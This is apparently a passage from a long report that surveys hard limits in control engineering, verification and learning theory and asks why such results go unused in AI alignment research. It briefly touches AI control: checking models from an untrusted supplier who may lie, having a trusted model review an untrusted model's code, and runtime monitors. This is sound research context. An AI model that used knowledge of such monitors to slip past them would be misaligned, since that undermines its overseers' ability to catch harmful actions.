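| Checking that a model is nearly the best takes at least about √d examples | Learning theory | Models from an untrusted supplier | Trust, and the data needed to replace it | The supplier may lie |
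| Bode's integral | Control engineering | Linear feedback loops | Bandwidth | Hardware works only up to some frequency |
| Xie-Guo threshold | Control engineering | Systems with a steep, unknown response | Data | The response can have any shape |
| Stabilising a system can take exponentially many observations | Control and learning theory | Long chains of variables | Data | The input acts only at the far end |
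| Short inputs can't produce every output | Control theory for language models | Models with a limited context window | Bandwidth, counted in tokens | The controller can only choose tokens |

A trained stick balancer runs into only some of these limits. Its network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each push, so undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from checking a single push, but proving a property for every sensor reading may take too long. A hundred successful runs still allow a failure rate of almost 3%. A buyer can measure that rate without trusting the supplier, but may need the supplier's help to find out efficiently whether a much better network exists. If the stick is only 10 cm long, every linear controller is fragile. The Xie-Guo threshold hardly matters, because engineers know the equations of a stick. The limit on long chains doesn't apply to one cart with one stick, and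 the limit on prompts matters only if a language model chooses the pushes.

Although these limits come from separate fields, some theorems combine ideas from two fields at once.

### How many bits a stick needs

Suppose a camera watches an unstable system and sends messages to a controller in another room. The data-rate theorem gives the least information these messages must carry if the controller is to keep the system stable. In a linear system, each unstable eigenvalue λ is a factor by which some deviation grows at every step. The number of bits per step, R, must satisfy

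R > log₂|λ₁| + log₂|λ₂| + …

where the sum covers all the unstable eigenvalues. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit Nair and Evans with the result that this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

The proof compares how fast the system expands the controller's uncertainty with how fast the messages shrink it, as Gupta and Murray explain in lecture notes. If errors double at every step, a controller that knows the state to within 1 cm knows it only to within 2 cm a step later. A one-bit message can at best halve that range to 1 cm, so with any further disturbance the uncertainty keeps growing. The controller therefore needs more than one bit per step.

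If the camera must choose each message from the same fixed list, controlling a deviation that grows by a factor a at each step takes a list of at least ⌊a⌋ + 1 messages, where ⌊a⌋ means a rounded down. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that this many messages are enough. Doubling therefore takes three possible messages, and growth by a factor of at least 1 but less than 2 takes two, which is one bit.

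The one-bit method is simple if no disturbance exceeds some size B. The controller keeps an upper bound C on the deviation, and the bit shows which side of the target the system is on. The controller pushes back by aC/2, leaving a deviation of at most aC/2 + B. With repetition, the bound settles at B/(1 − a/2), which is 4B for a = 1.5 and 20B for a = 1.9. Control therefore becomes much less accurate well before it becomes impossible. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, Kostina and colleagues use some of the bits to check whether the state is still within the bound. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the state again.

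If a deviation grows like e^(pt), a controller needs at least p/ln 2 bits per second to contain it, or about 4.5 for a 1 m stick and 14 for a 10 cm stick. In a linear model with small disturbances, a controller could keep the 1 m stick upright if it received only the direction in which the stick was about to fall, five times a second. An ordinary camera provides far more information than that, so delay is more likely to cause failure than a shortage of bits.

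The same sum of growth rates appears on the right-hand side of Bode's integral, so the two theorems measure instability in the same way. The data-rate theorem also covers nonlinear controllers. It allows the camera and the controller to compute any function of everything they have received, so more computing power can't lower the threshold.

Controlling an unstable system is harder when messages can get corrupted. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that a noisy channel still needs a capacity (the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably) of at least log₂ λ. On many such channels, the probability of a large deviation falls only as a power of its size, so very large deviations remain fairly likely however good the code is. Reliable communication usually relies on long delays, and an unstable system keeps moving away from its target during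 those delays.

Nonlinear systems have no single threshold. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), keeping the state near a point, keeping it inside a set, and stabilising it from every starting point are fundamentally different problems in these systems. In linear systems, the same formula gives the threshold for all three.

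### A stability question that no algorithm can settle

Engineers often build controllers that switch between several linear rules, such as a gentle one near upright and a stronger one further away. Even if each rule is stable by itself, switching between them may not be. Take two rules for a pair of numbers (x, y):

- Rule A replaces (x, y) with (2y, 0).
- Rule B replaces (x, y) with (0, 2x).

Using either rule twice in a row gives (0, 0). But if B and A alternate, (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), and the numbers grow without limit.

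*The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of linear rules, whether the state stays bounded under all patterns of switching between them. So undecidability can arise even for systems that have only two linear rules and contain no computer program.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis's proof starts from probabilistic automata, machines that read a word letter by letter and move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether some word takes it to a goal state with probability above a threshold such as ½. Each letter corresponds to a matrix of probabilities. They add a matrix that restarts the machine and doubles the probability that it had reached the goal. If some word succeeds with probability 0.6,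 reading it and restarting multiplies the total by 1.2, and 50 repetitions multiply it by about 9,000. If no word succeeds with probability above ½, products of the matrices stay bounded. A standard construction then combines all the matrices into two.

A similar result holds for systems that choose between two rules depending on which side of a flat boundary the state is on. A ReLU controller also switches between linear rules at flat boundaries, but its output doesn't jump there, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

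The undecidable cases all lie exactly on the boundary between stability and instability. The joint spectral radius is the largest factor by which any switching pattern can make the state grow per step, averaged over a long run. If it is below 1, checking all patterns of some finite length is enough to prove this. If it is above 1, some finite pattern makes the state grow each time the controller repeats it, and a search will eventually find that pattern. Both searches can go on forever only when the radius is exactly 1. An engineer who insists on a safety margin can therefore avoid the undecidability by approximating the radius, but no algorithm can do this in polynomial time unless P = NP.

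Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open whether an algorithm can always decide if the radius is strictly below 1. An algorithm could do so if repeating some finite pattern always achieved the largest possible growth rate, as the "finiteness conjecture" claimed. Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov, in *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, later proved that there are two 2×2 matrices for which every repeating pattern shrinks the state to zero but some non-repeating pattern does not. This refutes the conjecture but doesn't show that the question is undecidable.

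### Lyapunov functions and program invariants

Control engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system runs, such as the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Programmers use an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step, to prove that a loop never does something forbidden. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) uses barrier certificates to combine the two methods for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden jumps.

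Suppose feedback makes a stick's tilt x, in degrees, change at the rate −x + d, where d is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The stick starts within 1° of upright and must never reach 3°. The function

B(x) = x² − 4

is a barrier certificate. It is negative at every permitted start and positive at every unsafe tilt. It is zero at x = ±2, where it changes at the rate 2x(−x + d), which is at most −8 + 4 = −4. So B can't rise through zero, and the stick never tilts beyond 2°.

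Now suppose a program occasionally triggers a sudden push that replaces x with −x/2. If x was between −2 and 2 before the jump, it is between −1 and 1 afterwards. The statement "B is at most zero" therefore remains true through both the continuous motion and the program's steps. Programmers call such a statement an invariant, and *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) uses the same term. The x² in the formula comes from control engineering, since it works like a Lyapunov function as long as x is outside the range from −1 to 1. In general, a Lyapunov function proves safety if it is below some level at every starting state and above it at every unsafe state, as *Forward Invariant Cuts to Simplify Proofs of Safety* (2015) explains.

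A system with several modes, such as "balancing" and "recovering", can have a separate function for each mode. Prajna and Jadbabaie then add a condition for every possible change of mode.

Finding a certificate is generally hard, and so is checking one. Both involve proving that certain polynomials are never negative, which is NP-hard in general. Prajna and Jadbabaie instead try to write each polynomial as a sum of squares, for example x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1, which shows that it can't be negative. This search takes polynomial time if the degrees are fixed, but some polynomials that are never negative aren't sums of squares, so the method is sound but not complete.

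Prajna and Rantzer (2005) prove in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* that, under certain technical conditions, every safe system has a barrier certificate. A small example illustrates their argument. A system has four states and can move from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. It starts in state 1, and state 4 is unsafe. A certificate would assign each state a number that never increases along a move, with a number of at most zero for state 1 and a positive number for state 4. No such certificate exists, because the system can move from 1 to 2 to 4. If the move between 2 and 4 ran from 4 to 2 instead, assigning 1 to state 4 and 0 to the others would work. Every finite system of this kind has either a certificate or a path from the start to an unsafe state.

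This result is consistent with the undecidability theorems because it proves only that a suitable smooth function exists. That function might have no finite formula, or it might have one that nobody can find. The theorem also requires a bounded region in which some function strictly decreases everywhere. This excludes any region containing a state where the system can stay at rest, such as a stick balanced upright, although the proof can sometimes leave out a small area around that state.

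### Attempts at a common theory

In lecture slides from about 2006, Doyle listed four kinds of hard limit, named after Carnot (how much work a heat engine can do), Shannon (how much information a channel can carry), Bode and Turing. He called the theories behind them "fragmented and incompatible" because each assumes a different architecture. But he thought a more integrated view had begun to take shape.

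Part of that view is a version of Bode's integral that doesn't require a linear controller. Suppose a controller tries to cancel a sequence of disturbances but can react only after a delay of one step. The first error equals the first disturbance, whatever the controller does. Jensen's formula, a theorem about polynomials, gives a lower bound on the average logarithm of a sequence's frequency spectrum in terms of its first value. For many disturbances, the average equals this bound, so the average for the errors can't be lower, even if the controller is a neural network. Doyle applied the same trade-off to a model of how cells regulate their energy supply, in which stronger feedback keeps the supply closer to its target but makes it oscillate more.

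Computation proved harder to include. Doyle conjectured that "complexity implies fragility", which suggests that a system with no short proof of safety may be close to failure. Blondel and Tsitsiklis's theorem fits this idea, since its undecidable cases lie exactly on the edge of instability. ReLU verification fits less well, because it stays hard after small random changes to the weights. Such changes should usually make a problem easier if it is hard only near an edge.

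In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) connect information and feedback to thermodynamics. They prove that a controller holding a noisy system in a steady state must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to increase if the control stopped. Entropy measures how widely the system's possible states are spread.

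Take a single variable that grows at rate p and receives noise that adds 2D to its variance every second. To hold its variance at σ², the controller needs at least

p + D/σ²

units of information per second, where one unit is about 1.44 bits. The first term is the data-rate theorem's minimum. The second is the cost of precision, and it quadruples if the permitted spread σ halves. The formula also works for a stable system, where p is negative and the data-rate theorem requires no information at all.

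With more variables, the new bound can be weaker than the old one. A stick has one motion that grows at rate p and another that shrinks at the same rate, and their contributions to the total entropy cancel. The new bound matches the data-rate theorem's minimum only when it is applied to the growing motion alone.

A controller that makes the best use of limited information can sometimes act against its goal. Leighton and colleagues consider a controller that tries to keep a bit at 0 while the bit flips at random about once a second. The controller needs about 0.49 bits of information per second to keep the bit at 0 for 70% of the time, and 6.5 for 99%. The controller that needs the least information sometimes flips the bit from 0 to 1, because never making this error would require it to distinguish the two states more reliably than is necessary to meet the target.

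The same bound limits devices that use measurements to extract energy from heat. In one such device, the second law of thermodynamics alone would allow the maximum output with a finite rate of information, but the new bound shows that reaching that maximum requires an infinite rate. Leighton and colleagues mostly leave aside the energy that control uses, and they don't cover systems with memory or tasks with deadlines. Their theorem connects thermodynamics, information theory and control theory, but it places no limit on computation.

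### Ways around a limit

There are five common ways around a limit, and each works only against certain shortages.

| Remedy | Helps with | Doesn't help with |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the class of systems | Undecidability, network verification, unknown responses, long chains | Existing systems that nobody can redesign |
| Let the checker answer "don't know" | Undecidability, network verification | Limits on control |
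| Accept a probability of error | Testing, checking learned models | The data-rate theorem |
| Demand certificates | Untrusted suppliers, long searches for a proof | Systems without a short certificate |
| Monitor during use | Acts that a monitor can recognise and stop | Unstable systems without a backup controller |

Restricting the class of systems is the most widely useful remedy, because the designer may be able to choose a longer stick, a smaller network or an extra motor. But the right restriction depends on the question. *On the Joint Spectral Radius for Bounded Matrix Languages* (Bell, Halava and Hirvensalo, 2010) considers switched linear systems whose maximum number of switches is fixed in advance. It reports that an algorithm can decide whether such a system always converges to zero, but no algorithm can decide whether it always stays bounded.

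A checker can abstain because rejecting a safe system usually means losing only money or convenience, but a controller cannot, because doing nothing can itself cause failure, as when a stick it is balancing falls.

The results allow for a probability of error in two different ways. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) proves an upper bound on the probability that a run of a random system reaches an unsafe state. *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2019) gives a guarantee with an error probability and a confidence level, as in PAC learning. Neither kind of tolerance lowers the data-rate threshold. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that the channel still has to carry log₂ λ bits reliably even if arbitrarily large deviations are acceptable with some small probability.

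With certificates, whoever supplies the system has to find the proof, and a buyer who can check the certificate doesn't need to trust the supplier. A certificate can prove how much error a feedback loop tolerates, but it can't make a fragile loop robust.

Monitoring a system doesn't require predicting everything it might do, but the monitor has to act while the system can still recover. Monitoring works well with a certificate. For the stick above, a monitor could calculate B at every moment and switch to a simpler backup controller if B came too close to zero. This requires a backup that can recover the stick from that state and a channel fast enough to carry the measurements.

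No single theorem implies all the others, because each proof limits one resource and assumes the rest are unlimited. The data-rate theorem allows unlimited computation, so it can't show that verifying a network is slow. The hardness proof for ReLU networks assumes the checker knows every weight, so it can't show how many tests a buyer needs. A system can also face one limit without facing another. A network that classifies X-rays has no feedback loop, so Bode's integral doesn't apply, but verifying the network can still be extremely slow. A linear rule for balancing a 10 cm stick takes only a few lines of algebra to verify, but the feedback loop remains fragile.

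When one limit follows from another, both usually concern the same resource. Blondel and Tsitsiklis could carry undecidability over from automata to switched controllers because a faster computer or a better algorithm wouldn't help with either. Deriving Bode's integral in the same way would require translating a limit on computation into a limit on bandwidth, but the integral holds even for a controller that computes instantly.

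## Why a result known in one field goes unused in another

Few researchers work with all of these limits, so someone who needs one of them may never have heard of it. Two control engineers and a machine learning researcher have described such gaps from their own experience.

### Three witnesses

Stein studied control as an undergraduate and graduate student in the 1960s. During that time he came across Bode's integral for stable loops once, in a chapter that no teacher had assigned. He next saw it in the mid-1970s, in a controversial paper by Isaac Horowitz. He first heard of the version for unstable systems in a conference talk in 1983. He remembers someone remarking that it was "just a version of Jensen's theorem", which mathematicians had long known. He suspects that this made the result seem less valuable to some listeners.

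Stein thinks the neglect had practical consequences. The teams designing the X-29's controllers used automated design tools from early on, which hid the limit from them. But knowing the integral might not have been enough, because Grauer later found Stein's calculation too imprecise for design.

In his preface to the 2003 printed version of Stein's lecture, the control theorist Karl Åström found it strange that control researchers had never given Bode's results the attention that signal processing researchers gave Claude Shannon's. He recalled young control scientists saying after the lecture that they had thought only controllability and observability mattered. Controllability means that inputs can take a system to any state, and observability means that its outputs reveal its state. A very short stick, for example, has both properties but is still nearly impossible to balance.

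Both men admired Bode's work, and Stein was giving a lecture named after Bode, so neither was a neutral observer. They also describe neglect within control engineering, which a barrier between fields could not explain. Teaching has since changed in at least some places. Zheng (2022) covered the integral in *Fundamental Limits (II)*, a lecture for a linear control course at the University of California, San Diego, though part of the lecture was a review for the final exam.

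Recht (2026) discusses the gap between fields in *At least it's an ethos?*, a blog post for his graduate course at Berkeley. He writes that AI researchers build something and patch the faults as they appear, while control theorists want difficult mathematics before anyone builds anything. He adds that robust control is seldom taught, and he isn't sure Berkeley ever teaches it.

MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) did teach students how much modelling error an LQR controller tolerates, but what students learn about control also depends on the department. In *Maximum Principles*, Recht (2026) says that machine learning classes treat control as a special kind of optimisation, where you write down a model and a goal and let an algorithm find the controller. He objects that this hides much of what feedback does. A student taught this way could design many controllers without plotting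 how much each one amplifies disturbances.

### What two reference lists leave out

If a field overlooks a result, papers in that field should rarely cite it. Reference lists therefore provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Five results from earlier sections make a reasonable test: Bode's integral, the Xie-Guo threshold, Blondel and Tsitsiklis's undecidability theorem, Butler and Finelli's calculation about testing, and the complexity of verifying neural networks.

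The preprint of Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists 103 references and Pérez-Acle lists 39, none of them about any of the five results. But at least one of the five has reached the literature on the limits of AI alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues, along with a newer theorem that verifying some transformers is EXPSPACE-complete.

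Two reference lists are very weak evidence about a whole literature. Even if the two papers were a random sample, finding no citation of Bode's integral in either would only give a 95% upper bound of about 78% on the share of such papers that cite it, since (1 − 0.78)² is about 5%. Bringing that bound below 10% would take 29 complete lists with no citation. The two papers were also not chosen at random, and the published version of the survey may have a different list.

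Some omissions are also justified. Pérez-Acle asks whether a gatekeeper can certify programs that have unlimited time and memory. Bode's integral has no bearing on that question, so he had no reason to cite it. He did look beyond AI research, citing work on security and on monitoring programs as they run.

The omissions matter more in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, which aims to collect impossibility results from many fields. Five of its 44 main entries come from control theory or cybernetics, including an information-theoretic limit closely related to the data-rate theorem. Bode's integral would fit well in the survey's trade-offs category, but all five entries there concern preferences, fairness, ethics or duplicated agents. Brcic and Yampolskiy say they left out many machine learning theorems that were too narrow in scope, and they expect that they missed relevant work in other fields.

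The survey mainly took controllability and observability from control theory, the two ideas that Åström's young scientists thought were all that mattered. Researchers probably borrow what another field's textbooks emphasise, so a result that the field's own students rarely see is unlikely to spread beyond it.

A paper can also misstate a result it cites from another field, and a citation count won't reveal the error. The survey claims that a system's state can't be controllable unless it is observable. This is false under control theory's standard definitions. A motor can move a cart to any position on a track even if no sensor measures where the cart is, so the cart is controllable but not observable. The two properties are dual, but the duality relates one system's controllability to the observability of another system, in which the inputs and outputs swap roles.

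### What studies of citation have found

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson gave the best-known example of neglected knowledge, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". One set of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off circulation to the fingers, tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. Nobody had connected the two findings until Swanson read both sets of papers and proposed fish oil as a treatment.

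A clinical trial with 32 patients tested the idea in 1989. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had the syndrome on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease. So two literatures can together support a useful conclusion that neither supports alone. One successful case doesn't show how often this happens, and most pairs of unconnected literatures would probably yield nothing useful if combined.

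Daril Vilhena and colleagues (2014), in *Finding Cultural Holes*, measured how far specialised language separates fields. They used citations among papers in the JSTOR archive to identify fields, then counted phrases in the full texts. They modelled each field as having a code that gives its common phrases short codewords. For example, if a field uses four phrases with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, its best code averages 1.75 bits per phrase. If a reader's field uses the same phrases with probabilities ⅛, ⅛, ¼ and ½, the reader's code averages 2.625 bits per phrase for the same text, so communication is two thirds as efficient.

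"Finding Cultural Holes" reports that communication between fields becomes less efficient as they get further apart in the citation network, at a rate that varies by field. Jargon divides the ecological sciences sharply, while the social sciences are relatively integrated. Citation distance alone therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to read work from another field.

Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola (2021) asked whether jargon also reduces a paper's citations. Among 21,486 articles about caves, a subject that attracts biologists, geologists and archaeologists, those with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations. This correlation doesn't establish that jargon was the cause, because papers on narrow topics may both need more jargon and have fewer potential readers. It also doesn't show whether the missing citations would have come from other fields.

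The study closest to AI safety is *Mind the Gap!* by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025). *Mind the Gap!* analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety community or the ethics community. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two.

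The 80% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If one community were four times as large as the other, 68% of collaborations would stay within a community even if everyone chose partners at random. The concentration of links is more informative, because it suggests that contact depends on a few people and could break down if they left. But neither community is control engineering or formal methods, and people can use a theorem without collaborating with the person who proved it.

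### One word, several meanings

Unfamiliar jargon is easy to recognise, but it is harder to notice when two fields use the same word for different things. Vilhena and colleagues' measure would miss this confusion because it counts phrases regardless of meaning.

| Word | A meaning in AI research | A meaning elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Limiting the harm an untrusted model can do, for example by having a trusted model review its code | Choosing inputs so that a system stays within a wanted set (control engineering) |
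| Robustness | Small changes to an input don't change the model's answer | A feedback loop stays stable even if the model of the system is wrong (control engineering) |
| Verification | Deciding whether to accept a decision after reading an explanation of it | Proving that a system meets its specification (formal methods) |

"Robust" has at least three more meanings. *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals*, Parrilo's 2019 lecture for an MIT machine learning course, lists robust statistics (1960s), robust control (1980s), robust optimisation (1990s), robust economics (2000s) and robust machine learning (from about 2015).

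A design that is more robust in one of these senses can be less robust in another. Suppose x changes at the rate x + u, where u is the force from a motor, and compare the rules u = −1.01x and u = −3x. If the sensor reading is off by 0.1, u changes by about 0.1 under the first rule and 0.3 under the second, so the first is more robust in the machine learning sense. But if the motor delivers 2% less force than expected, the first rule no longer stabilises the system, whereas the second tolerates a loss of almost two thirds. Someone who searched for papers on robustness could easily find advice that makes a controller worse.

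Different words can't be the whole explanation, because Bode's integral was just as obscure to Stein, who knew the language of control perfectly well.

### Results that assume less travel further

A more basic obstacle is that the fields prove theorems about different kinds of systems. Rice's theorem applies to any program with enough memory, which describes almost any AI system if one ignores physical limits. Bode's integral requires a linear feedback loop, and nobody has a useful linear model of a language model's conversation.

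This may be why so many AI impossibility papers start from computability. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can certify, for every agent, whether it is an artificial general intelligence, and therefore that no agent can run such a procedure on its own code. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement is true in every finite structure. So a question about all finite systems can be undecidable even though each system is finite. For one fixed finite system, according to the paper, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

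Theorems with weak assumptions are easy to apply but reveal little about any particular system, as the dispute over containing a superintelligence showed. Results with stricter assumptions can be more informative, but checking that those assumptions hold takes knowledge of both fields.

Results on the complexity of network verification probably spread more easily because they concern neural networks and use terms that every computer scientist learns. By the same reasoning, Butler and Finelli's calculation should spread easily. It requires no equations for the system, only inputs and a way to recognise a failure. It also bears directly on demands such as Yao's that high-stakes systems fail at most once in a billion cases. If papers that make such demands generally overlook the calculation, the reason can't be that the fields use different kinds of model.

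### Incentives and relevance

Publication incentives could also discourage people from using old results. The comment about Jensen's theorem suggests that Stein's colleagues valued novelty over usefulness. Stein complained that control journals increasingly rewarded abstract mathematics over its practical consequences. In *Structured Uncertainties*, Recht recommends learning some mathematics as a check on overconfidence, and jokes that nobody will make any money that way. This evidence is anecdotal, and showing that incentives cause the neglect would require data on how editors and employers treat such work.

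Sometimes people know about a result and are right not to use it. In *Small World Models*, Recht (2026) doubts that most small robotics demonstrations require sophisticated robust control, because feedback can make up for a poor model. For example, a deviation might grow by 10% at each step in one system and shrink by 10% in another. If the controller subtracts the full measured deviation at each step, only a tenth of it remains after that step in either system.

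Conversely, two systems may look alike without feedback but behave completely differently with it, for instance if one has a filter between the controller and the state. Recht doubts that this problem is widespread, except in complex aerospace systems, but he advises engineers to check for delays and noise between a command and its effect. Checking for these is much less work than taking a course in robust control, and would catch some of the same faults.

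Even a successful combination of two fields can have modest results. *What We've Learned to Control* (Recht, 2020) reviews research that used high-dimensional statistics to study how well one can control an unknown linear system. The research required new mathematics, but Recht concludes that it mainly showed that control engineers had been solving this baseline problem about as well as possible for 50 years. He thinks it brought nobody closer to solving new problems in robotics.

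The difference in models is enough to explain why most AI impossibility papers omit Bode's integral and the Xie-Guo threshold. Different vocabulary may explain why authors don't notice the exceptions, such as a language model that steers a robot. The two reference lists don't support a firmer conclusion, because a theorem would be absent whether an author had never heard of it or had rejected it as irrelevant.

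### People who work in both fields

Researchers do not always neglect results from other fields. Many of the theorems on learning to control an unknown system came from people who use both statistics and control theory. In *Machine learning in the wild*, Beyer (2015) interviewed Recht about connecting robust control and reinforcement learning. Recht published a survey of reinforcement learning from the viewpoint of control in 2018. The annual conference Learning for Dynamics and Control began a year later, and Recht and Parrilo were among the editors of its 2020 proceedings. In 2023, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues published a tutorial on statistical learning theory for control engineers.

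Universities have followed with courses such as Nikolai Matni's graduate course *Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2021), which covers learning a model from data, using it to build a robust controller and verifying the result. The course requires a solid foundation in linear systems, probability and optimisation, so it mostly reaches students who already know some control theory. Leong and Doyle wrote their paper on stick balancing for readers who are not experts in control.

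Researchers differ on how learning and control should divide the work. *The driver and the engineer* (2020) compares reinforcement learning to a racing driver, who aims for the best expected performance, and robust control to the engineer who builds the car and worries about the worst case. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) is more sceptical of learning, and tries to identify which control problems would benefit from it and which are inherently unsuited to it. Some of the theory has also reached practising engineers. *Understanding the Limits of Machine Learning*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, quotes a researcher who advises asking whether one has the right system before asking whether one has the right algorithm. An extra sensor or actuator may help more than a better learning method.

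Most of this work concerns robots and other physical machines. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that control theory should also be central to AI alignment. Perrier complains that much alignment research consists of observations about specific models, which makes techniques hard to compare, and that it uses too little control theory, especially the theory of controlling random systems. He proposes dividing an AI system into ten layers, from hardware up to society, and stating what people can measure and change in each. This could reveal, for instance, that a poorly designed training-data pipeline undermines a safety filter in the next layer up.

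Perrier answers the objection that a system with billions of parameters is too complex for control theory by arguing that the field has methods for uncertain systems, and that even an approximate model can provide useful bounds. Such a bound applies to the real system only if one also knows how wrong the model can be, and nobody currently has a reliable way to find this out for a language model.

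Perrier's worked example shows how easily a method can be borrowed without the conditions on its use. Random noise moves a model's weights during training, a single score measures the model's behaviour, and a Kalman filter estimates all the weights from that score. A linear rule then corrects the weights. This is an LQG controller. Perrier stresses that the filter and the rule are jointly optimal, but Doyle's counterexample showed that this optimality doesn't guarantee any margin for error.

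The example also has a simpler problem, which is that the weights are not observable, in the control theory sense, from the score. If there are two weights and the score is their sum, the score gives no information about the difference between them. If noise keeps changing that difference, uncertainty about it grows without limit, so the filter never reaches the steady state that the example assumes. The same happens with any larger number of weights if the noise affects them independently. Developers have the weights, so they could avoid this problem by reading them directly. The proposal to use control theory doesn't depend on this example, but anyone adopting the field's methods would also have to heed its warnings.

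### How to measure the neglect directly

A better study would start with a defined population, such as every paper since 2020 that claims a general limit on verifying or controlling AI. Counting citations in all of them would avoid the tiny sample but still miss some uses of a result, because authors often use a famous theorem without citing its original source, or cite a textbook instead. Readers would also have to search the text for the theorem's name and for the idea itself.

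Measuring neglect would also require judging which results are relevant. Experts from control engineering, formal methods and statistics could read each paper's main claim, with the references removed, and say which known results would change or qualify it. The list they choose from should include some irrelevant theorems, to reveal experts who consider their own field relevant to everything. The rate of neglect would then be the share of relevant results that the papers don't use. Stein's experience suggests that control engineers also neglect relevant results within their own field, so the same measurement on control engineering papers would provide a baseline.

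To find out why a result goes unused, researchers could ask authors whether they knew of it and, if so, why they left it out. Such answers are unreliable because authors may misremember or be too proud to answer candidly, so an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could contact authors who have just posted a preprint and send a random half of them a one-page explanation of a relevant theorem from another field. Judges who don't know which authors received the explanation would then check whether the next version of each paper changed its claims. If 10% of authors would change their claims anyway and the explanation raised this to 30%, about 60 papers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

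A third group could receive the same theorem in its original field's vocabulary. If only the plain version led authors to revise their papers, language would be the main barrier. If neither version did, the researchers could ask the authors whether they considered the theorem irrelevant or had no incentive to revise.
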